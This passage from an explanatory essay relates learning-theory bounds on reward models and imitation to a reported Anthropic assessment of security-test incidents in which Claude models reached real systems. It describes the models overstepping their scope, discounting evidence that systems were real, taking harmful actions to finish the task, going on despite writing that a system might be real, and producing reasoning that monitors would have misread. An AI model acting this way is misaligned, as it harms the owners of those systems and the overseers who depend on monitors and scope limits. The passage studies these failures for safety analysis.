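The problem would be solved if the reward model were within ε of the true quality for every possible letter, just as closeness at every input solved it for disagreement-based regression. The policy with the highest score would then be at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the reward model could overrate the former by at most ε and underrate the latter by at most ε. But, as before, a sample cannot establish closeness at every input.

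The hospital can limit the optimisation instead. With N = 16, at most 1.6% of the letters would be worthless. This also limits improvements, so an excellent kind of letter that the original model wrote 1% of the time could make up at most 16% of the letters. The hospital can also collect new ratings of the policy's own letters and retrain the reward model, but further optimisation then changes Q again. AISI notes that this online training still allows single errors, and lists as an open question whether anyone can bound how far the learned reward diverges from the true objective over a long training run.

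### An agent that discounted the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. It found no sign that they pursued any other goal or tried to hide what they had done.

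The theory of self-generated inputs fits part of this. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic replayed parts of the record with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, because its continued activity had weakened the reminder's effect.

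Anthropic also showed the evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of context, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each piece came from a real system and nobody had asked the original model. A second incident allows a fairer comparison, because the model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone.

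That second model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each group of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. A bound on the average error per step cannot distinguish them, because it does not determine how errors depend on each other.

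The incidents also involved a shift in the inputs. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its scope. A learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs might have helped, but only if it recognised the situation as unfamiliar even though the instructions described an ordinary exercise.

Reward misspecification is a less certain explanation. An agent that is rewarded for completing a task and not penalized for harm outside it has an incentive to be reckless. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning.

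These formal models leave out the weak connection between what the model wrote about its situation and what it did. At one decisive point in the record, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the system was real. The model then wrote that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from taking that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. These experiments used edited records, so the exact percentages may not apply to other situations.

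The theorems about learned values and rewards assume that the agent acts on its predictions, so that more accurate predictions lead to better actions. The theorems about imitation bound errors in the actions directly, but only relative to the expert whose behaviour is in the training data. Neither kind covers an agent that acknowledges a risk and continues anyway. Asking for help would not be a safeguard if the agent's stated doubts did not affect whether it asked. A monitor that relied on the agent's reasoning could also fail. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.
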